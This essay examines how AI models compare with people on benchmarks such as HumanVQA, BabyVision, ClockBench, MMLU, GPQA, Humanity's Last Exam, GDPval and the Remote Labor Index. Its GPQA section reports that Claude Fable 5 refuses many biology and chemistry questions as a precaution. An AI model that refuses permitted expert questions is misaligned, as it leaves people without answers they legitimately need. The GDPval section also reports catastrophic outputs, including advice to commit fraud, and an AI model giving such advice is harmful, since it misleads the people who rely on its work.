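Systems tested on ImageNet assign every photograph to one of the same 1,000 classes. In visual question answering (VQA), the system instead receives each picture with its own question, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate or what colour a distant car is. It then chooses one of several options or writes a short answer. Developers usually test vision-language models this way.

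Some questions can be answered without seeing the picture. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) measured this by replacing the images in several benchmarks with written captions. This lowered one model's score by less than 7% on three widely used tests of academic and mathematical questions, so a high score on those tests is weak evidence of good vision. On VisReason, a benchmark of visual puzzles that the paper introduced, the model's score fell by 48%.

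The human side of the comparison has received less attention. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced VQA benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one stated a time limit for its participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can repeat them from the published descriptions.

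### Four ways of looking at a picture

To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each item to two answer options. They tested 100 people online and 20 in a laboratory, and later gave 33 more people some of the items with all their original options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials.

Each person answered under four conditions. The picture either stayed until the person chose to continue or appeared for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move the eyes. The question came either before or after the picture. The table shows the results of the 100 online participants and how many of the 20 vision-language models scored higher.

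| What people saw | Accuracy | Share known, if the rest were guesses | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture for 80 ms, then the question | 66.9% | 34% | 13 |
| Question, then the picture for 80 ms | 68.7% | 37% | 13 |
| Picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% | 52% | 7 |
| Question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% | 62% | 6 |

The third column is a simple correction for guessing, which is not in the paper. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest between two options will score k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus one. By this measure, people knew nearly twice as many answers in the best condition as in the worst, although the pictures and questions were the same. (The model counts in the two middle rows also come from a comparison of published accuracies, and one of the seven models is ahead by only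 a tenth of a point.)

Reading the question first added 5.2 points when people controlled the viewing time but only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds to view the image. The effect of the viewing condition ranged from about 7 points on a test of matching captions to pictures to 24 points on a test of everyday scenes.

Whether seven of the 20 models count as better or worse than people therefore depends on a choice that most papers don't report. Kang and colleagues recommend the last condition as the standard, because a model also has the question while it processes the picture. That seems right, but this condition doesn't show the best that people can do. When participants could look for as long as they liked, they typically looked for only two or three seconds, far less than ImageNet's trained labellers took.

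The count of six also depends on which models the researchers chose. Most of the 20 were small or at least a year old. The two models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, scored 93.5% and 88.4%, well above people's scores in every condition.

Gemini and GPT-6 Luna still outscored people on a harder test. It had 192 items with their original answer options, four on average. People who read the question first and set their own pace scored 57.8%, compared with 79.2% for Gemini and 80.3% for GPT-6 Luna. The items came from four of the ten benchmarks. In two of those four, many questions depend on fine detail, which the human participants found particularly hard.

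### Small objects on a small screen

The V\* benchmark tests whether a system can find small details in high-resolution photographs. Its published human score is 98.95%. In the experiment, people who read the question first and took as long as they liked scored 60.6% on V\* items, about ten points above chance. After a glimpse, they scored 48.0%, no better than guessing.

The two figures come from different tests. The published score covers the whole benchmark with its original options, while Kang and colleagues used 96 of its items with two options each. Fewer options should have made the test easier, so the change in options can't explain why people did so much worse.

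The display is a more likely explanation. The pictures were between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide, and nobody could zoom in, so a sign that is easy to read in the full photograph may be unreadable at that size. Making the pictures larger within this range raised accuracy across all ten benchmarks by only 2.7 points, so many of the smallest objects were probably too small at every size. Kang and colleagues suggest testing this by adding a zoom condition. Until someone does, the 60.6% is best read as a score for people who saw a small picture and couldn't zoom in, and it doesn't show that the original 98.95% was wrong.

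Models also do worse when they receive less detail. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 88% of all 960 items correctly when it could divide a picture into up to 1,280 pieces, but only 76% when it was limited to 16. Comparing a model that sees the full photograph with a person who sees a shrunken copy therefore partly measures the effect of shrinking the picture.

Some published baselines were closer to the new results. On Winoground, where people match captions to pictures, the published human score was 89.5% and the new one 87.5%. On MMVP, which tests whether a system detects visible differences between similar pictures, the scores were 95.7% and 82.5%. The real gap on MMVP is probably wider, because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right.

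### Errors on different items

Two test takers can have the same accuracy and very different abilities. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. They may have missed the same 20 questions, or the person may have missed 20 about tiny objects and the model 20 about how objects are arranged. In the second case, a company that replaced the person with the model would exchange one kind of mistake for another.

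To measure this, researchers count the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the errors fell at random, a model with accuracy a and a person with accuracy h would differ in this way on a share of items equal to

a(1 − h) + h(1 − a).

When both accuracies are 0.8 and the errors overlap only by chance, exactly one of the two is expected to be wrong on 32 items in 100. That number would be zero if they missed the same items and 40 if they never missed the same item. Kang and colleagues divide the observed number by the expected one and call the result the disagreement ratio. It is 1 if the errors overlap only by chance and lower if the two tend to miss the same items.

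The human answer to each item was the majority answer of the four to nine people who saw it in a given condition. The closest match between any model and any group of people had a ratio of about 0.6. The ratio between one participant and the majority of the others was lower, about 0.37, when participants read the question first and set their own pace. People's errors therefore resemble other people's errors much more than any model's.

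The items that people missed and models got right were mostly about detail. For the eleven strongest models that process the picture and question together, 76% of these items came from V\*, MME-RealWorld (another benchmark of high-resolution pictures) and RealWorldQA, which together supplied only 30% of the test. On one V\* item, 13 of 14 models answered correctly, but at most two of five people did in any condition.

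The models' errors did not follow this pattern. For each of 518 items, at least 85% of the people in the best condition answered correctly. All eleven strong models got 261 of these right. Each of the other 257 was missed by at least one model, but only two were missed by nine or more. So most questions that are easy for people are also easy for most good models, but a given model still fails on some, and it is hard to predict which.

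These counts also show how the models compare with a human majority vote, which the paper doesn't discuss. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 items that the majority got right in the best condition, but got at least 32 right that the majority missed, so it was ahead by at least four items. Gemini made about 62 errors in all, so it shared about 34 of them with the majority. No model got more than 71 items right that the majority missed, so the majority missed at most about 105 of the 960 items and was right on at least 89%, which is higher than the scores of the other five "superhuman" models. Its lead over three of them is small and depends on counting tied votes as correct, as Kang and colleagues do. Still, as with face matching, a group does better than several models that beat the average person.

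### Models that miss what a glimpse would miss

Six of the 20 models are dual encoders, an older design that converts the picture and each possible answer into separate lists of numbers, then chooses the answer whose numbers best match the picture's. Such a model has to summarise the picture without using the question. The other 14 pass the picture and the question to a language model together.

As Kang and colleagues expected, the two designs made different errors. Five of the six dual encoders made errors most like those of people who glimpsed the picture before seeing the question, while the sixth made errors most like those of people who read the question first. Of the 14 other models, 11 made errors most like those of people who worked at their own pace.

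Dual encoders may resemble people who only glimpse an image because they were the least accurate models, and a weak model tends to miss items that are hard for everyone. When the researchers shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, most dual encoders resembled glimpse viewers just as much as before. Most of the other models matched self-paced viewers more closely than their shuffled versions did, so accuracy alone doesn't explain their resemblance. The matches for individual models are uncertain, since only five of the 20 were stable when the researchers resampled the items.

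The results rule out one easy substitute for human participants. The researchers told 12 models how a person had viewed the picture and asked them to predict that person's answer. The accuracy of the predictions changed by at most 3 points between viewing conditions, compared with 14 points for people, and the predictions came no closer to people's actual answers.

### Puzzles for children

Other researchers have looked for visual tasks that nearly everyone can do and models can't. For *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 picture puzzles of 22 types, using children's textbooks and tests of visual development as a guide. In one puzzle, three winding lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the task is to match each item to its bin. Gemini 3 Pro followed a line correctly until it crossed another, then continued along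 the wrong one.

Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all the questions and averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model when the test came out in January 2026, scored 49.7%. The table shows some of the puzzle types, with the best score by any model on each.

| Puzzle | Adults | Best model, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count stacked blocks, including hidden ones | 100% | 20.5% |
| Find two identical pictures among similar ones | 80.0% | 26.5% |
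| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% |
| Follow lines that cross | 89.5% | 31.6% |
| Count the copies of a pattern | 92.7% | 61.4% |
| Continue a logical sequence of shapes | 100% | 67.9% |

Models did best where a rule can be put into words, such as "each shape turns by a quarter", and worst where the answer depends on an exact contour or on following one line among several. Chen and colleagues attribute this to models turning shapes into descriptions, which lose the detail. The scores fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

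Eighty children from a single school, in groups aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, also attempted 20 of the puzzles. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. Each of the 20 answers is worth five points, so the age comparisons are only rough.

Most of this gap closed within six months. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own new model (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026)). Fable's score is 3.6 points, or about 14 questions, below the adults' average. Stronger models have come out since, so the remaining gap may have closed too.

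The January and July scores are not directly comparable, because in July the models could write and run Python programs. A program can enlarge part of a picture, measure it, or trace a line pixel by pixel. The benefit varies greatly between tests. In the same table, Fable's score rose with Python from 94.8% to 98.6% on mathematical problems with pictures, and from 23% to 46% on another set of visual puzzles. The table gives BabyVision scores only with Python, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better vision. Practice may also have contributed, because the puzzles had been public since January.

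The Python scores are a fair measure of whether a system can solve such puzzles, because people use aids too. Chen and colleagues note that people often solve a maze by drawing on it. But the July scores don't measure what a model can see in a picture without aids.

### Counting what overlaps

Objects that are easy to count when apart are much harder to count when they overlap or hide one another, because the counter has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The stacked blocks in BabyVision are an extreme case, since some are completely out of sight and the counter has to infer them from the ones above. In January, every model got fewer than a quarter of those questions right.

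VisReason also has a counting category, where the task is to find every example of some pattern in a crowded scene. People scored 66.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 50.0%. This is weaker evidence of a gap than the BabyVision result. The published scores imply that the category has only 46 questions, so the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The researchers also ran Gemini at a low reasoning level to save money. And the task is not effortless for people, who make mistakes a third of the time.

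Differences between models remained large in late 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026), last updated in November by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools, gives Gemini a score of 71.6 for counting and Kimi K3 a score of 46.0. Kimi K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision with Python, which suggests that a high score on one set of simple puzzles doesn't guarantee reliable counting elsewhere. The page doesn't compare either model with people.

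### Reading a clock

ClockBench, created by Alek Safar, tests whether models can read analog clocks. Its questions cover telling the time, adding to it, moving the hands and converting between time zones, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The allowed error depends on the clock and is larger when there is only an hour hand. In the first results, people's accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 13.3% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 8.4% for GPT-5.

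On a later version of the leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model from Alibaba ranked first with 39.4%. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering scored 14.4%. The chat version of GPT-5 likewise beat its high-reasoning version, 32.8% to 11.1%. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't help if the model has misjudged where the clock's hands are pointing.

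Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports scores of 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for people. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.4 High. The gap had therefore shrunk from 76 points to 40 by April 2026, but it was still wide. No ClockBench scores seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026, and after what happened with BabyVision, it would be unwise to assume that they still fail.

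The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* offers a partial explanation. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the label, but much less well when it stops short, because they then have to estimate where the line would reach. An hour hand usually stops well short of the numbers. The same weakness would affect readings of speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges.

### Easy failures and claims about vision in general

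A misread clock may count against a broad claim of superhuman vision, but not against a claim about one other task. A system that finds more cancers on mammograms than radiologists do is useful even if it can't read clocks, and a failure on ClockBench gives no reason to doubt its mammogram readings.

A claim of superhuman vision in general implies that people no longer have an advantage at ordinary visual tasks. An average over many benchmarks can't establish this, since a large lead in naming birds may hide a complete inability to follow a line. The BabyVision results were good evidence against any such claim in January 2026, and the failures on clocks still were in April.

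One could object that this standard is unfair because people fail at easy things too. They missed V\* items that nearly every model got right, and nobody concludes that people have poor eyesight. But the small display probably caused those errors, and a magnifier would probably fix most of them. A comparable test would give models their usual tools, and the best models with Python mostly didn't fail on BabyVision. The general claim is therefore better supported than it was in January, but establishing it would take new scores on clocks and crowded scenes, with people tested on the same pictures.

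Researchers choose these tasks because models fail at them, so the results may exaggerate how bad models are, and a BabyVision score shouldn't be treated as a measure of overall vision. The failures still matter because some of these skills are parts of real jobs. A boiler inspector has to read pressure gauges, and a model that misreads half of them can't do the inspection alone, however well it answers other questions about the photographs.

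## Examinations written for experts

SuperGLUE left out tasks that needed specialist knowledge, but the tests that replaced it consist mostly of such tasks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. MMMU pairs university-level questions with images, and Humanity's Last Exam collects very hard questions from academics in over a hundred fields. Companies often compare their models with "human experts" on these tests, but the phrase refers to different people each time.

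| Test | Where the human score comes from | Human score | Recent high score by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | An estimate based on other examinations | 89.8% | Over 90% |
| GPQA | PhD-level specialists, each in their own field | 65% | 96.3%, on a subset |
| MMMU | College students with textbooks | 76.2% to 88.6% | 81.0%, on a harder version |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Nobody | None | 55.5% |

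### An estimate based on other examinations

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions, each with four options, from free websites. In one law question, a salesman ignores a sign telling trespassers to proceed at their own risk and is injured by an explosive the owner buried in the driveway. He can claim damages, because American law does not allow deadly traps even against trespassers.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) estimates expert accuracy at 89.8%, but no expert took the test. The estimate uses 95th-percentile scores from real examinations where these were available, such as about 87% on the American medical licensing examination, and "an educated guess" where they were not. The people who took the test were crowdworkers, who scored 34.5%. Blind guessing gives 25%, so they knew only about one answer in eight.

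In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model was the first to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. That was 0.2 points above a human expert score that was partly guesswork. By January 2025 leading models scored above 90% on the test, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

### Specialists in and out of their field

GPQA, which Rein, Hou and colleagues released in 2023, has a much better human baseline because specialists answered the actual questions. One physics item gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks how much their energies must differ to tell them apart. A physicist can work out the answer from the fact that a short-lived state has no sharply defined energy.

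People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they admitted afterwards. The higher score is a better estimate of what a careful specialist can do, but the lower one is fairer for comparison with models, whose scores include all their mistakes. People with similar training in other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

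Model scores now usually come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, alongside human scores of 65% and 34% that come from the larger set. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) explains that Diamond contains questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Because the original specialists' answers helped determine which questions were included, their own scores on Diamond are too high to use as a baseline. Inside Job gives a human score of 69.7%, from new specialists OpenAI recruited in 2024 to answer the Diamond questions. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 27 points higher than they did, far more than sampling error on 198 questions could explain.

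A published score may combine answers from more than one model. Claude Fable 5 refuses many biology and chemistry questions as a precaution against misuse, and testers can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this substitution. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, below that of the human specialists. The drop comes from the model's safeguards, not a lack of knowledge, but a chemist who needs an answer may care both whether the model knows it and whether the model will give it.

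### College students with textbooks

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) also reports scores for "human experts", who were 90 final-year college students, three for each of 30 subjects. Each student answered 30 questions in their own subject and could consult textbooks but not the internet. One computer science question requires knowing that a double circle in a diagram of an abstract machine marks a state in which the machine accepts its input. GPT-4V, the best model in the original tests, identified the circles but did not interpret them correctly.

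The worst, medium and best "expert" scored 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. Since no student answered questions in more than one subject, each of these experts must be a composite of 30 people. If the best student was chosen separately in each subject, the range may be mostly luck. A student with a true accuracy of 82.6% will typically score about 7 points too high or too low on only 30 questions. Among three equally good students, the best would then average about 88.5% and the worst about 76.7%, nearly the same as the published figures. (The effect would be somewhat smaller in practice, because the three students answered the same questions.)

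Models can also answer some MMMU questions without looking at the picture. A text-only version of GPT-4 scored 34.9%, compared with 26.8% for always choosing the most frequent option in each subject. *MMMU-Pro* (2024) attributes such results partly to questions that don't require the picture and partly to clues in the answer options, and introduces a harder version of the test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on that version in November 2025, according to the software company Vellum. That score can't be compared directly with the students' 88.6% on the easier test.

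Even clearly outscoring the students would be weaker evidence than outscoring practising professionals. Yue and colleagues warned that an MMMU score does not show where a model ranks among skilled adults.

### A test that nobody could take

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, has 2,500 questions by about a thousand contributors. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of an ancient inscription in Palmyrene script. The organisers first tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. This selection partly explains why models scored very low when the test came out.

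*ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, states that human experts average over 90% on HLE. It cites Phan and colleagues when describing the test, but they report no human score. No single person could supply one, because the test covers subjects as different as hummingbird anatomy and Palmyrene, and hardly anybody knows both. The contributors could presumably answer their own questions, but a score based on that would be close to 100% by definition. A useful human baseline would require other specialists in each field to answer the questions without seeing the solutions, as GPQA's did.

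In August 2026 Claude Fable 5, again with help from Claude Opus 4.8, was first on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* with 55.5%. The ranking uses the 2,158 questions without pictures. Nobody has measured how well any one person would do on all of these questions, or how well specialists would do in their own fields. The score is almost certainly higher than any one person could reach, and it may well be lower than what the right specialist would score in most of the fields.

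### Three fields and one average

The same difficulty affects any test that averages over several fields. The scores in this made-up example are percentages.

| Who answers | Law | Medicine | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 88 | 45 | 34 | 55.7 |
| Doctor | 41 | 92 | 49 | 60.7 |
| Physicist | 39 | 44 | 90 | 57.7 |
| Each specialist in their own field only | 88 | 92 | 90 | 90.0 |
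| Model A | 82 | 85 | 82 | 83.0 |
| Model B | 97 | 95 | 81 | 91.0 |

Model A scores more than 22 points higher on average than each of these people, but lower than the lawyer in law, the doctor in medicine and the physicist in physics. Model B has a higher average than the three specialists combined, but scores nine points lower than the physicist in physics. Either model is a better choice than any of the three people for someone who can ask only one source about everything, but a physics laboratory would still do better to ask the physicist.

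GPQA's published baseline of 65% is the score of a team in which everybody answers only the questions in their own field. A typical specialist who scores 65% in one field and 34% in each of the other two averages about 44%, if the three fields count equally. MMLU's 89.8% is also a team score, for a team of up to 57 members who are all among the best candidates in their subject.

A very high average leaves little room for a weak field if there are only a few fields. With three equally weighted fields, a model that averages 96.3% must score at least 88.9% in each. With 57 subjects, a model could average 90% while scoring zero in five of them. No leading model is that uneven today, but early ones varied widely. GPT-3's scores in 2020 ranged from 69% on American foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing gives. To support a claim about experts in a particular field,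 a developer has to publish the model's score for that field and a human score on the same questions.

### Wrong answers in the key

Label errors are harder to find in an expert examination than in a collection of photographs, because checking an answer requires another expert. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some are marked with a wrong answer, and others have several right answers or none. One econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which is missing.

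Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions checked. For one question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct was to send the American army to West Africa. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on those without faults. The scores on the full set therefore understated what the models knew about viruses.

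These errors also limit the overall score. Someone who knew every answer and had to guess on the faulty questions would score about 95.1%, with 93.5% from the sound questions and about 1.6% from lucky guesses. So once models score in the low nineties, a difference of a point or two between them is very weak evidence of which has more knowledge.

The errors in MMLU make the human figure of 89.8% too high for this comparison, because that figure comes largely from real examinations, whose answer keys are presumably better. An expert who answers 89.8% of the sound questions correctly and guesses on the faulty ones would score only 85.6% on MMLU. Google's 2023 claim was therefore probably stronger than its 0.2-point margin implied, if the 89.8% estimate was about right.

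HLE has a higher error rate. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined HLE's chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% (± 4 points) had answers that contradicted published research. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element that decays within milliseconds and is probably not a gas. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* explains that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

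Phan and colleagues then ran their own check, in which experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The latter figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how they defined an error. Some of the disagreement may also be genuine, since specialists argue about questions at the edge of what is known.

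The way the organisers selected questions probably made the problem worse. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong recorded answer, and models can answer 80% of the other 95. Rejecting every question the models get "right" removes 76 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. Of the 24 questions left, 5 (21%) are faulty. The ImageNet photographs that every model missed had the same problem.

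If 15.4% of HLE's answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%. Claude Fable 5, which scored 55.5%, would then have answered roughly two thirds of the correctly keyed questions right. It would also be very hard for human experts to average over 90%, as *ReThinker* says they do, because correct answers to more than 15% of the questions would be marked wrong.

### Questions that models have seen before

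Contamination means that test questions were in a model's training data, with or without their answers. A contaminated model may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Contamination is almost unavoidable with MMLU because its makers copied the questions from public websites. GPQA's makers asked people not to post its questions online, to avoid contamination.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Usually only the developer can do this, and the search will miss a question that someone has translated or reworded. Outsiders can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the answer options than to a shuffled one, since a model that wasn't trained on the question should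 give both orders about the same probability.

Reproducing errors in the answer key is another sign that a model may have memorised it. Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty MMLU questions as on the sound ones, which they considered possible evidence of memorisation. The evidence is weak for law, because a common fault there is that the question doesn't name the country. A model that assumes American law would give the recorded answer without having seen it before.

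Rerunning a public test does not reveal contamination. Epoch AI, a research group, compared companies' reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own independent results and found them close. Grok 4, for example, scored 87.5% according to its developer and 87.0% in Epoch AI's test. This is good evidence that the companies reported their results honestly, but both tests used the same public questions, so any memorised answers would have raised both scores.

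Models that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. When Google (2026) tested a Gemini model on HLE with web search, it blocked sites that might contain the benchmark's answers, such as Hugging Face, where researchers share datasets.

### New questions and open problems

The best check for contamination is a set of questions that the model can't have seen. Phan and colleagues kept some of HLE's questions private so that a much higher score on the public ones would raise suspicion. But a lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were.

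Recent models have continued to improve on private questions. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, medicine and finance, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists it as a private dataset, although a sample is public. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored 40 on it, seven points more than the previous leader. Wrong answers lower the score, so guessing doesn't help, and most of the gain came from more correct answers. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the gain, but it is possible that they do, because anyone who tests a company's model has to send the questions to that company's computers.

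Open research problems are stronger evidence still, because they have no answer key to leak. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system for writing computer-checked proofs, solved a problem about factorials from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of unsolved questions. Nobody knew of a published solution they could have copied. AI systems have since settled much more famous problems. Memorization is no longer a plausible main explanation for high scores on expert examinations.

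This doesn't show how many points of a particular MMLU or GPQA score come from memorised answers, and a proof about factorials is not evidence of whether a model knows more virology than a virologist. Examination scores are also a poor guide to research ability. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on HLE alone would not show that a model could do research independently. A low score doesn't rule out research ability either. Gemini 3 Pro, then one of the strongest models available, scored only 37.5% on HLE two months before the Erdős proof, so models were beginning to solve open problems while still failing most of the examination's questions.

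## Paid professional work

Examination questions have short answers that a computer can mark. Professional work usually produces something longer, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a floor plan, and many different versions would be acceptable. Researchers who test AI on such work therefore ask people to compare the system's product with a professional's, much as researchers do when they test translation systems.

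### Tasks from 44 occupations

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work that covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The team chose occupations that account for a large share of wages and involve mostly computer work. It then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned their own past work into tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that the professional supplied. Each task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

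Other professionals from the same occupations graded 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled products, which they ranked. This method, blind preference grading, lets graders consider things that are hard to write into a marking scheme, such as layout and relevance, but it is slow. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

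The grading was only partly blind. Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes, so some graders may have guessed which product came from a machine.

### Reading a win-or-tie rate

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did best in the first results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A rate of 50% would mean parity with professionals only if there were no ties. Suppose two products are equally good on average and graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties. Each side then wins 40% of the time, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore close to parity but below it.

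Pairs of graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement is presumably human label variation, because two experienced people can reasonably prefer different reports. Random differences between graders also move every model's rate towards 50%, which makes a weak model look better than it is but has little effect on a model already near 50%.

The comparison may favour people in one respect, because the professional who wrote the request also supplied the work it asked for, and so knew exactly what the request meant.

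Some of the losses had little to do with professional skill. Over half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to inspect its files before submitting them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points.

The 47.6% figure is now more than a year old and almost certainly too low for current models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Artificial Analysis leaderboard showed GDPval results as Elo ratings. Elo ratings are calculated from contests between pairs of competitors, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They are useful for ranking models, but they don't show how often a model matches a professional unless professionals are rated on the same scale.

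### What happens when the model loses

A product can lose a comparison and still be good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these ratings, the second professional thought GPT-5's product was the better one. In nearly half, they judged it acceptable but weaker, and in about 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all the ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

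GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. That means that at most about 18% of all its products lost and were unfit for use, and at most about 2% were catastrophic. (There is no human figure to set beside these, because the severity ratings covered only GPT-5's losses.)

The paper also estimates how much time a professional would save by trying the model first and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, checking its work takes R, doing the task by hand takes H and the model's win rate is w, the expected time is

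M + R + (1 − w) × H.

For GPT-5, the estimated total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, compared with 404 minutes without the model. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a person, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster, because checking took almost two hours and most of the work was then redone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, professionals would have been slower than without it. The estimate is probably too pessimistic about GPT-5, since it assumes that a professional would throw away every product that lost, including the acceptable ones.

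The win rate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It gives a loss over a catastrophic mistake the same weight as a loss over an ugly chart. A professional's work on a task cost $361 on average, and GPT-5's cost less than a dollar, so a company that used all of GPT-5's work without checking it would save about $360 a task. If 1.8% of tasks ended in a catastrophic mistake, the saving would disappear once the average catastrophic mistake cost $20,000, which is a small sum for a wrong diagnosis or a fraud case.

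### What the requests leave out

GDPval's requests include details that a real client or manager often leaves people to work out, such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing such details, GPT-5 did worse, and it struggled most with finding out what the task required.

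GDPval doesn't allow questions or comments on a first draft either. The test also excludes tasks that require talking to other people, specialised company software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge about how an organisation works. These omissions probably helped the models of 2025. They could also hide a strength of later models, which get no credit for revising their work well after criticism.

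### Projects that freelancers had already finished

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that people had sold. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, bought samples of past projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and added some from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, although half the projects took less than 11.5 hours.

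Three evaluators compare each AI product with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Most of these were cheap, and together the six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total for all projects.

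Many of the failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, or a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. About 18% of the products had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every product fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the products would agree on 95.1% of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about which products deserve to pass. That question matters more as the pass rate rises. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI products became more complex. They also rechecked every product marked as a success, which guards against passing bad work.

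### From 6 projects to 99

The published rates all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which the last column shows.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
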